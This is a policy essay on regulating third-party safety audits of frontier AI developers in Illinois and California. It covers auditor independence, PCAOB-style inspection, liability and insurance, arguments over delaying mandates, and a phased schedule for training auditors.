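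A sensible rule would ban conflicts of interest that an auditor can end, such as owning shares in the client, accepting a fee that depends on the result, discussing a job with the client, or doing consulting work for it. Strict bans on these would exclude few people for long. Because an auditor can't undo five years at OpenAI or a friendship from graduate school, the rule would have to treat past jobs and friendships differently. A short cooling-off period and a ban on the closest relationships would remove the worst cases, and other safeguards would have to deal with the rest.

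One safeguard is to separate expertise from authority over the audit's conclusion. A former Anthropic researcher could explain to the audit team how the company's tests work and where staff might cut corners, while a lead auditor with no ties to Anthropic decided on the conclusion. A specialist from a different organisation should also repeat a sample of the tests, since the lead auditor may not know enough to notice if the researcher is too lenient. If the researcher and the specialist disagreed, the report would include both views.

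The state could also discourage developers from dismissing a critical auditor. When a listed American company changes auditors, it must publicly disclose any recent disagreement with the old auditor about the accounts, and the old auditor files a letter stating whether it accepts the company's version. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI audits that would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and Illinois could require both documents in such terms. A developer could still replace its auditor after a harsh report, but the next firm, the attorney general and the developer's investors would know about the disagreement.

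## Who would inspect and discipline the auditors, and who is liable for a wrong audit?

Independence rules do little if nobody checks whether auditors follow them, and neither Illinois nor California has assigned anyone to routinely inspect AI audits. Auditors of American listed companies have had an inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), since 2002. Its inspections probably make audits better, but its recent history shows how much such a body depends on the politicians who oversee it.

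### How the board inspects an audit

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Only six firms are large enough for annual inspections.

Inspectors pick some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the working papers, concentrating on the parts most likely to go wrong, and question the audit team. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the conclusion when signing, rather than redoing the audit. If a company valued its inventory at $50 million and the auditor never tested that figure, the audit is deficient even if the figure was correct.

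The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. After the board settles the report, the firm has another 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, to review it. The board publishes its findings on individual audits but withholds criticisms of the firm's quality control, unless the firm fails to fix those problems within 12 months. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released withheld parts of two reports for this reason. A similar rule would suit small AI audit firms, which could otherwise lose their few clients over a fault they could have fixed in a month.

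In a separate process, the board can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing listed companies and revoke a firm's registration. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

### The Big Four's sudden improvement

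The most common measure of a firm's performance is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The combined rates for the Big Four come from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

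| Year of inspection | Big Four deficiency rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025 inspectors found faults in 5% of the audits they examined at each of Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. At the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, the rates were 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined.

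These rates don't measure how often company accounts are wrong. Inspectors choose some audits because they are risky, and the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts contain a material error.

The fall to 8% may overstate the real improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that if earlier improvements had continued at the same pace, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 6,000. The board dated its report on EY two months after its May reports on Deloitte and KPMG, which might mean that EY persuaded the board to remove some findings.

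That calculation rules out luck, but it can't distinguish better audits from more lenient inspections. The 2020 rate of 12%, which the article leaves out, makes 8% look less strange. BDO's and Grant Thornton's results suggest that inspectors were still willing to find faults, although those results would look the same if the board had been lenient only with the biggest firms. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the drafts secret. An inspector of AI auditors could avoid this problem by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why.

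### Inspections seem to make auditors tougher

The best evidence that inspections work comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't, before and after inspections began.

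Lamoreaux found no difference in quality between the two groups beforehand. Afterwards, auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. These are indirect measures, and countries that admit inspectors may have improved in other ways at the same time. But the study suggests that even the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful, as back-checks did in Gujarat.

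### The board's political masters

The Supreme Court left the board in place after a constitutional challenge in 2010, but it allowed the SEC to dismiss board members without giving a reason. In 2024 the Court ruled that the SEC must normally go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud, which gave auditors an argument against the board's private disciplinary hearings.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Senate removed that provision, but the SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The board's 2026 budget was cut by 9.4%, from $399.7 million to $362.1 million, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease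 for 2026* (2025). Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget is lower again, at $350 million, and still needs the SEC's approval.

Some of this is defensible. Canadian Accountant reports that the fees listed companies and brokerages pay for the board fell by 18.4%. PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* says the board also plans to focus more on firms' quality control systems, which could catch problems that affect hundreds of audits. But in June the board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

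Umesh reports that one of the board's new priorities is to focus its investigations on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This would be a bad model for AI, because an overseer might wait years for a catastrophe before punishing anyone, even if auditors were signing reports without checking the evidence.

### What peer reviewers and accreditation bodies would notice

Audit firms can also check each other through peer review, in which one firm examines another's quality procedures and a sample of its files. A reviewer has some reason to be lenient if it expects a rival to review its own work next. The largest American firms relied on peer review before 2002. A month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte.

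American firms that audit private companies still undergo peer review, usually every three years. In 2015 the US Department of Labor examined 400 audits of employee benefit plans and found major deficiencies in 39% of them. The department concluded that peer review had not improved these audits. The deficiency rate was 76% among firms that did the fewest such audits and 12% among those that did the most. If practice explains much of that gap, AI auditing could have the same problem, because a firm might do only one or two audits a year. Peer review would also be awkward because many AI evaluators share donors and former colleagues.

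Assessors from an accreditation body visit an audit firm's office to check its procedures and staff records, and often watch an audit in progress. These visits can reveal an unqualified team before it does much damage. But auditors behave well when an assessor is watching, and TÜV Rheinland had official approval throughout the years it missed the fraud at the breast implant maker PIP.

| Check | What the checker examines | What it is good at finding | What it could easily miss |
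|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Working papers from finished audits | Conclusions without enough evidence | Facts the developer hid from the auditor |
| Peer review | Quality procedures and some files | Poor records and weak procedures | Bad habits that the reviewer shares |
| Accreditation | Procedures, staff and perhaps a live audit | Unqualified staff | Carelessness when nobody is watching |
| Re-performance | The developer, with the first auditor's access | Lapses the first team overlooked | Lapses that neither team's methods can detect |

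### Repeating an audit from the beginning

Re-performance is the most thorough of these checks. A second team gets the same access as the first, audits the same period without seeing the first team's conclusions, and then compares results. Gujarat's engineers repeated individual measurements, but a second audit team would also repeat judgements, such as which releases to examine and whether a lapse was material.

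Suppose both teams check 40 releases. Each finds 4 that broke the developer's rules, but only 2 releases are on both lists. The teams agree on 36 of the 40, or 90%, which sounds excellent. But most releases were fine, so two teams that each picked 4 releases at random would agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

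Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is mediocre for two teams with the same evidence.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many lapses both teams missed. The second team found 2 of the 4 lapses the first team found, so it seems to catch about half of all lapses. It found 4 in all, which suggests a total of about 8. The teams found 6 different lapses between them, so about 2 probably remain. The true number could well be higher, because both teams tend to miss the lapses that are hardest to find.

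When two audit teams disagree, an overseer should distinguish disagreements over facts from disagreements over judgement. If only one team noticed that a test never took place, the other was probably careless. If both noticed but only one thought it mattered, the criteria may be too vague. Identical conclusions can also hide a disagreement. In Europe, all eight platforms were found to comply with a rule on influencer marketing, but their auditors had interpreted the rule differently.

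Repeating one of the twelve light audits each year, chosen at random, would add eight person-months to the total of 96. The developer would have to preserve its logs and the model versions that the first team tested. The Illinois act gives access only to the auditor that the developer retains, so legislators would have to extend access to a second team.

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They also want it to adapt as quickly as private companies, which may be hard to combine with government approval. The PCAOB, for example, adopted a quality control standard in 2024 that takes effect only this month, after the SEC's final clearance in November (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). In the meantime, Brundage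 and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of auditors' work, which would not need a new law.

The PCAOB has created an enforcement unit called "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*), but it can't simply start to inspect and discipline AI auditors. Its legal powers cover audits of listed companies and brokerages, not audits of AI safety.

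A new overseer could be tiny. If two inspectors spent a month on each of twelve Illinois audits, the work would take 24 person-months a year and cost about $1.2 million, assuming a specialist costs $500,000 a year and works ten months of it. The Illinois act already lets the state's emergency management agency charge large developers to cover the act's administration, so legislators could fund inspections the same way. But with so few audits, the overseer couldn't publish a useful deficiency rate. One bad audit out of twelve is 8%, the same as the Big Four's latest figure, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 38%. The overseer should instead describe what each auditor got wrong.

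Desai, Schellman's chief executive, also wants independent quality reviews of auditors' work. She argues that two developers could satisfy the White House accord with assessments of vastly different rigour, and calls for minimum qualifications, transparent methods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from some of these rules, but her call for quality reviews is less self-serving because reviewers would examine Schellman's work too.

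### What California and Illinois can do to a bad auditor

From 2029, anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the website of California's Government Operations Agency. According to the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, the agency may then investigate and obtain the information it needs. The law doesn't require the agency to inspect auditors who attract no complaints. New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that complaints will be rare, particularly since outsiders won't see the working papers. An auditor's own employees are most likely to know about a bad audit, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to silence or punish staff who report one.

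An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to fix the problem. This makes sense for a missing disclosure, but it can't undo a clean report that a hospital relied on six months ago.

California can also suspend or end an auditor's designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy requires the agency to consider poor documentation, misrepresentations, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's competence. Designated auditors must report every year on their methods and funding, but not on mistakes in past audits. An auditor that lost its designation could keep working as long as it stayed on the registry.

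Illinois has no equivalent powers. The Illinois General Assembly's act penalizes only developers, so the attorney general couldn't use it to fine an auditor who signed a clean report without opening any files. Even for developers, the penalties are modest. Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

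The Illinois act doesn't expressly let officials demand an auditor's working papers. It does exempt any papers they receive from disclosure under public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to see some. The attorney general might obtain them in a lawsuit. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations but preserves their rights under other laws, so anyone harmed by a bad audit would have to rely on contract, negligence or fraud law.

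### Who could sue the auditor?

The developer could sue most easily because it has a contract with the auditor, but it is unlikely to complain that its audit was too lenient. People who relied on the report have more reason to sue, but their legal position is weaker. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence, because allowing such suits could leave the firm owing unlimited sums to people it had never heard of. Other states have since adopted different rules about who can sue.

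Under the Illinois Public Accounting Act, someone other than the client can generally sue a licensed accountant for negligence only if the accountant knew that the client wanted the work mainly to benefit or influence that person. METR doesn't have this protection, so if METR and Deloitte made the same mistake in separate audits, the hospital might be able to sue METR but not Deloitte.

Someone injured by an AI system would also have to show that a careful audit would have prevented the injury. That would often be difficult, because an auditor has no power to stop a release and the developer might have ignored a warning.

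### Too little liability, and too much

The amount an audit firm could lose in a lawsuit can affect how thoroughly it checks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra month of checking would cost a firm $50,000 and cut its chance of losing a lawsuit over the audit from 5% to 2%. If a lost lawsuit costs $1 million, the extra month reduces the firm's expected lawsuit costs by $30,000, which is less than the firm would spend on the checking. If a lost lawsuit costs $3 million, the reduction is $90,000, so the extra month is worth the expense.

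At $1 billion, even the careful firm faces an average loss of $20 million on a $400,000 job. A large accounting firm would refuse the job. A small firm with $2 million in the bank might accept, because it can't lose more than it has. Unlimited liability could therefore leave the riskiest developers with the auditors who have the least to lose. Company auditors do avoid legal danger to some extent. The accounting researcher Susan Shu (2000) found that they were more likely to resign from clients whose risk of lawsuits had grown.

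A cap on damages keeps careful firms in the market. In Germany, a negligent auditor of a listed company owes at most €16 million, but the cap doesn't apply if the auditor was grossly negligent or broke the rules on purpose. A similar cap for AI auditors would still make the extra month worthwhile.

Brundage and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith auditing and safety research. Auditors would be protected only if they followed established best practices, and the paper warns against a liability gap. If the law protected both the auditor and the developer it had approved, an injured person might have nobody to sue. The best-practice condition is hard to apply while those practices are unsettled. A court could easily check whether an auditor kept records and disclosed conflicts, but would struggle to decide whether three weeks of attacking a model's safeguards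 was enough. An early safe harbour could cover claims about the choice of test method, where experts disagree, and leave auditors liable for skipping tests or misreporting results.

SB 813 treats a qualifying audit as relevant but not conclusive when a court decides the developer's own liability. Suppose a model helps an attacker shut down a hospital, and patients sue the developer. The developer could present its audit as evidence that it took care, and the patients could reply that the auditor checked the dates of the tests but never tried the safeguards. This is a sensible compromise. If a clean audit settled the case, developers could escape liability with a light audit and would look for the most lenient auditor. They would have less reason to pay for good audits if courts ignored them altogether.

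Liability is worth little to victims if the auditor can't pay. None of the three state laws requires auditors to carry insurance, but legislators could require a minimum amount of coverage, perhaps $5 million. Insurers would then have a reason to charge careless auditors more, and an overseer's inspection findings would help insurers identify them. Insurers that want to exclude AI risks might refuse to cover AI auditors, so a state should find out whether auditors can get coverage before requiring it.

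## Should mandatory audits wait until qualified auditors exist?

Illinois legislators heard the case for waiting before they passed SB 315. On 13 May 2026, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing in the bill that "would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that senators then added rules on who could audit and what an audit had to include, and moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028. The Senate passed the bill 52–5. The remaining opponents had some good objections, but most of them justify limiting what the first auditors conclude rather than having no audits.

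### What the opponents wanted instead

NetChoice, an internet trade association, called the audit "an impossible compliance obligation". In testimony to a House committee, its vice president Bos (2026) argued that a developer would have to choose between hiring auditors who didn't exist and risking a fine of up to $3 million. Bos wanted an independent study, and no audit requirement until the study was finished and the missing standards and auditors were in place. A week later, Bos (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill or at least strike the audit clause.

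"Impossible" is too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to comply, testified for the bill, and six companies have since agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of this month. Large developers can afford an audit more easily than their smaller rivals, so their support is partly self-interested. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). That is plausible for light audits, which would need about ten full-time people at most, but not for deep ones.

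Bos also asked how an auditor could judge whether a risk was "unreasonable" when the bill didn't say whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe was acceptable. After the amendments, Ninia Linero of TechNet, another trade association, told senators that auditors would still have to make "highly subjective determinations". More time to train auditors won't solve this, because a legislature or regulator has to set the acceptable level of risk. Until one does, auditors can check whether the developer ran its tests but draw no conclusion about whether the risk is acceptable.

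The cost to start-ups was another common objection. The $500 million revenue threshold deals with most of it for now, but Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, told senators that the amount "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. If he's right, the number of companies that need auditors could rise quickly.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked Illinois to settle four questions before requiring audits: whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent and accountable, and whether it needed a licensing scheme. It preferred the approach of Virginia and Connecticut, which are studying or piloting independent verification. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wanted Illinois to wait for results from California and New York, and pointed out that Colorado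 had already needed to revise its AI law.

CCIA asks the right questions, but a study done before audits become mandatory can only count the auditors who exist without that requirement. Illinois could also have ordered a study due in 2027 without changing the date of the first audit.

In California, industry groups thought even a registry was premature. A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce warned that AB 1405 would lead to costly and inconsistent audits, and preferred voluntary outside assessments or self-assessments until the field matured (California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, 2025). In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the coalition called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". It said auditors should be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct.

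The committee's analysts replied that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards. A registry would be a modest start on such a framework. The coalition fairly complained that AB 1405 asked too little of auditors, but it's hard to see how the state could discipline auditors without first knowing who they are. The wait can also be long. Legislators had dropped audit requirements from at least four California bills, including the state's main law on frontier AI, and by July 2026 had not enacted any.

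### A weak audit can make people less careful

The Center for Democracy and Technology, which wants more oversight, warns that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Bogen, who co-wrote that warning, fears that checkbox exercises will produce "false confidence".

Suppose three of ten developers have serious lapses, and a weak audit has a 10% chance of finding them. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a developer with a clean report still has a 28% chance of having serious lapses, compared with 30% before the audit. An audit with a 70% chance of finding them would reduce that to 11%.

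A weak audit does harm mainly when people trust it too much. A hospital might cancel its own tests because the report was clean, or legislators might decide that they have dealt with the problem. Delaying mandatory audits would prevent this, but it would leave the hospital with only the developer's own statements, which can also be falsely comforting. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system", because the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing.

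A law could reduce the danger without postponing the audits. It could require the auditor to write the public summary and list at the top everything the audit didn't cover. It could also forbid developers from advertising an early audit as evidence that their models are safe.

Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, who supported the Illinois bill, told Schweikert he worried that modest standards could become the long-term norm. This is hard to prevent, since firms that make money from light audits will have a reason to defend them. The best protection is to set dates for stricter audits in the original law, so that nobody has to win a second political fight to get them.

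### Why the date has to be believable

Supporters of early mandates expect people and money to follow a guaranteed market. Oakland Privacy, which supported AB 1405, argued that when a new market appears, people change what they do to meet the demand, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The group still wanted the state to help this process.

Whether firms train auditors before a mandate takes effect depends on how likely they think the mandate is. Suppose it costs an audit firm $190,000 to train a specialist, who would add $300,000 to its profits over five years if audits became compulsory, but nothing if they didn't. Training pays only if the mandate has a better than 63% chance of taking effect. If the firm puts the chance at 80%, the expected return is $240,000 and it trains someone, but at 50% the return is only $150,000 and it waits. If a legislature has already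 postponed the date once, firms may no longer believe the new one.

The number of Pentagon cybersecurity assessors grew quickly as a fixed date approached, which supports this argument. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found evidence against it in New York City, where the hiring law "resoundingly failed to create a robust third-party auditing ecosystem". But employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, and those with a biased tool didn't have to stop using it, so the mandate was easy to avoid and didn't guarantee auditors much work.

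Illinois's mandate is harder for a developer to avoid, but Congress could still replace it. A version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have overridden new state requirements on third-party audits of frontier AI, according to MLex (2026). Transformer reported this month that the latest version would leave stronger state laws in place. An audit firm deciding whether to hire still has to consider what Congress might do next.

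Another argument for starting now is that auditors need real cases before they can write good standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the way to learn what AI systems should be tested against was "to prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". Anthropic now wants binding tests, but its earlier argument supports the Chamber's voluntary trials about as well as it supports a mandate, since a willing company can help auditors improve their methods. Auditors learn much less from voluntary trials about companies with something to hide, which can decline, as the City of Glasgow Bank did.

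The claim that firms and universities will train new auditors depends most on a credible deadline. Didech's claim about existing firms depends on one much less, and the safeguards against false comfort would work without one. Better standards depend mainly on whether somebody can read and compare the auditors' working papers. Even with a firm deadline, a mandate reaches unwilling companies only if the state enforces it.

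A law can set a firm deadline for audits without punishing developers for a shortage of auditors. It could excuse any developer that approached every eligible auditor six months before the deadline and published their refusals. A government examiner could then do a basic check in place of the audit, so the developer would still face some scrutiny that year.

### What each way of starting gradually gives up

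| Design | What it makes easier | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Later start | Training auditors and writing rules | At least a year of audits, and some belief in the next date |
| Largest companies first | Finding enough teams | Audits of dangerous models from small developers |
| Narrow scope first | Getting consistent answers | Any judgement on whether the company's rules are good enough |
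| Limited assurance first | Finishing each audit quickly | Confidence that the auditor would have found a lapse |
| Accountant and AI specialist sign jointly | Using people who have only half the skills | Lower fees, and one person who is clearly responsible |
| Government examiners | Keeping the developer from choosing its examiner | Specialists whom private audit firms also need |

Delaying mandatory audits helps only if someone uses the time to prepare auditors. Illinois gave auditors an extra year but made no one responsible for training them or writing their rules. The draft Great American AI Act would have a federal centre license auditors, who would then check large developers twice a year. Anthropic instead wants developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law passing, while the government explores licensing and arranges pooled funding. Anthropic already has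 evaluators, so it could meet this deadline more easily than a competitor that has none. But the requirement would provide some outside scrutiny while officials worked on licensing.

Starting with the largest companies could miss dangerous models made by smaller ones. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill, in 2024, he warned that regulating only the biggest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. There are too few auditors to cover every developer at first, but the law could let a regulator add a small developer whose model showed a dangerous capability in government tests.

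A narrow scope is probably the most useful of these limits, because auditors can check records consistently before anyone has agreed on how much risk is acceptable. Writing about New York's frontier AI law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab objects that auditors who check only compliance "have only verified a story", like a detective who asks only whether an alibi is consistent. Schwab wants legislators to require audits of the adequacy of a developer's framework even before regulators have written the criteria, because otherwise the regulators may never write them. A legislature could start with audits of records and still follow this advice by setting a date for adequacy audits in the same law.

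Limited assurance works best in combination with a narrow scope, because the auditor still needs a clear rule to check.

Joint teams need a rule for disagreements. If the accountant thinks the records are complete and the AI specialist suspects someone edited them, the report should contain both opinions. Otherwise the more senior partner, who will often be the accountant, could settle a technical question by rank.

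### Government inspectors who work at the plant

The inspection of American nuclear power plants is a well-tested example of direct public inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It has normally kept at least two at each operating plant. These resident inspectors have an office on the site and can enter almost any part of it without warning. They watch tests and repairs, visit the control room, and read the company's own records of faults. Specialists from regional offices come to examine matters such as fire protection.

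The NRC charges plant operators fees that cover most of its costs, but operators can't choose or dismiss their inspectors. Resident inspectors may not own shares in the companies they inspect, and they must move to another site after several years to keep them from becoming too close to the staff. Illinois's emergency management agency, which will receive the AI audit reports, has run its own inspection programme at the state's nuclear plants, so the idea would be familiar there.

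Inspectors with permanent access can still miss problems. Resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Workers discovered the damage in 2002.

Nuclear inspectors also have precise rules to apply. For example, an emergency generator may have to reach full speed within about ten seconds, which an inspector can time. AI examiners would have few such rules at first. They could still learn a lot by sitting in on the meeting where executives decide whether to release a model, and then reading the test results the executives saw.

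Placing two resident examiners at each of five to twelve developers would take 10 to 24 people, more than the 4 to 10 full-time auditors needed for light audits. Examiners therefore wouldn't solve the shortage of specialists, and government salaries would make them hard to recruit. Their main advantage is that the developer can't dismiss them. It makes sense to use them where that matters most, at the largest developers and at any company that can't find an auditor.

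A temporary government scheme, like the one Representatives Jacobs and Beyer are drafting, needs a date for handing audits over to private firms. If the government audits free of charge with no end date, those firms will have little reason to train auditors. But handing over too much is also risky. Schwab points to the Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing's own employees do more and more of the certification of its aircraft. The 737 MAX was certified with a flawed control system, and 346 people died in two crashes. A government that hands AI audits over to private firms should keep enough examiners to notice when those firms do them badly.

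### A schedule for a law passed in 2027

Suppose a state passes an audit law in mid-2027 that covers ten developers. The schedule below combines several of these designs. Its targets are illustrative, and the number of auditors includes everyone trained to work on an audit team, not only team leaders.

| Year | Developers audited | Trained auditors | What auditors conclude | Who may lead | Test before the next stage |
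|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | None | 20 by December | Nothing yet | Officials grant temporary permits for past work | 20 people ready; rules for checking records published |
| 2028 | 5 largest | 20 | Limited assurance that staff ran the promised tests on the right models | An accountant and an AI specialist with permits, jointly | At most 5 errors in 100 repeated checks; 40 auditors ready |
| 2029 | All 10 | 40 | Reasonable assurance on the same question | As in 2028, but new leaders must pass a mock audit | Two teams agree on at least 18 of 20 capability tests; 60 auditors ready |
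| 2030 | All 10 | 60 | Also limited assurance on the quality of tests and safeguards | As in 2029 | Teams find at least 7 of 10 planted weaknesses; 90 auditors ready |
| 2031 | All 10 | 90 | Deep audits, with reasonable assurance on records and limited assurance on safeguards | Licensed individuals who have passed the mock audit, at accredited firms | Legislators review the results |

A light audit takes four people two months, so 20 auditors could staff all five audits in 2028 even if they all ran at once. In 2030, adding three risk evaluations a year at each developer would bring the work to 320 person-months, enough for 32 full-time people. Deep audits of all ten developers would need 68 full-time people. The targets of 60 and 90 auditors leave time for training and for audits that overrun.

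Some of these people will leave, often for the companies they audited. If a fifth leave each year, the state would need 24 new auditors for 2029, 28 for 2030 and 42 for 2031. Including the original 20, that means training 114 people to end up with 90. At $190,000 each, the training would cost about $22 million. A levy to cover that over four years would charge each developer roughly $540,000 a year. Adding 42 auditors in a single year may be the least realistic part of the schedule.

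The test at the end of 2028 works like the back-checks in Gujarat. A second team repeats 100 randomly chosen checks and counts how many the first auditors got wrong. The test separates good auditors from bad ones well, since auditors who make mistakes in 2% of checks have about a 98% chance of passing and those who make mistakes in 10% have about a 6% chance. At half a day for each check, it would take only about two and a half person-months.

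The 2029 test would check whether two teams that examine the same models separately put them on the same side of an official danger threshold. The state would have to set those thresholds first. If it hadn't, auditors couldn't move on to the harder work, and the state would have little reason to blame them. Two teams can also agree because they both miss the same problems, so for the 2030 test, developers would weaken ten safeguards in a private copy of a model, and the auditors would have to find at least seven of the weakened safeguards.

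If auditors failed a test, they would repeat the same stage for another year. This would delay stricter audits, but the audits already required would continue. If fewer than 20 people were ready by the end of 2027, government examiners would check the records of the five largest developers in 2028. So that developers can't delay stricter audits by obstructing auditors, a check that failed because the company withheld its logs would count against the company, not the auditors.

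A shortage of auditors need not delay deep audits for all ten developers either. If only 50 auditors were ready for 2031, they would have 500 person-months. They could use 464 of those to do deep audits of four developers and repeat the 2030 audit at the other six.

Employees could report problems before any auditor is ready. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process and to give the person who reported a problem monthly updates. Employees can also call a hotline at the attorney general's office. A new law could open such channels in 2027 and let the first auditors read the reports, which might help them decide what to examine.

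The schedule's biggest weakness is that it may be too slow. Scott Wisor of the non-profit Secure AI told Illinois senators that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would double twelve times between mid-2027 and mid-2031. The regulator should therefore offer each test every six months and let auditors who pass early move on early. It should also be able to send government examiners to a developer immediately if a new model shows a dangerous capability, whatever stage the private auditors have reached.
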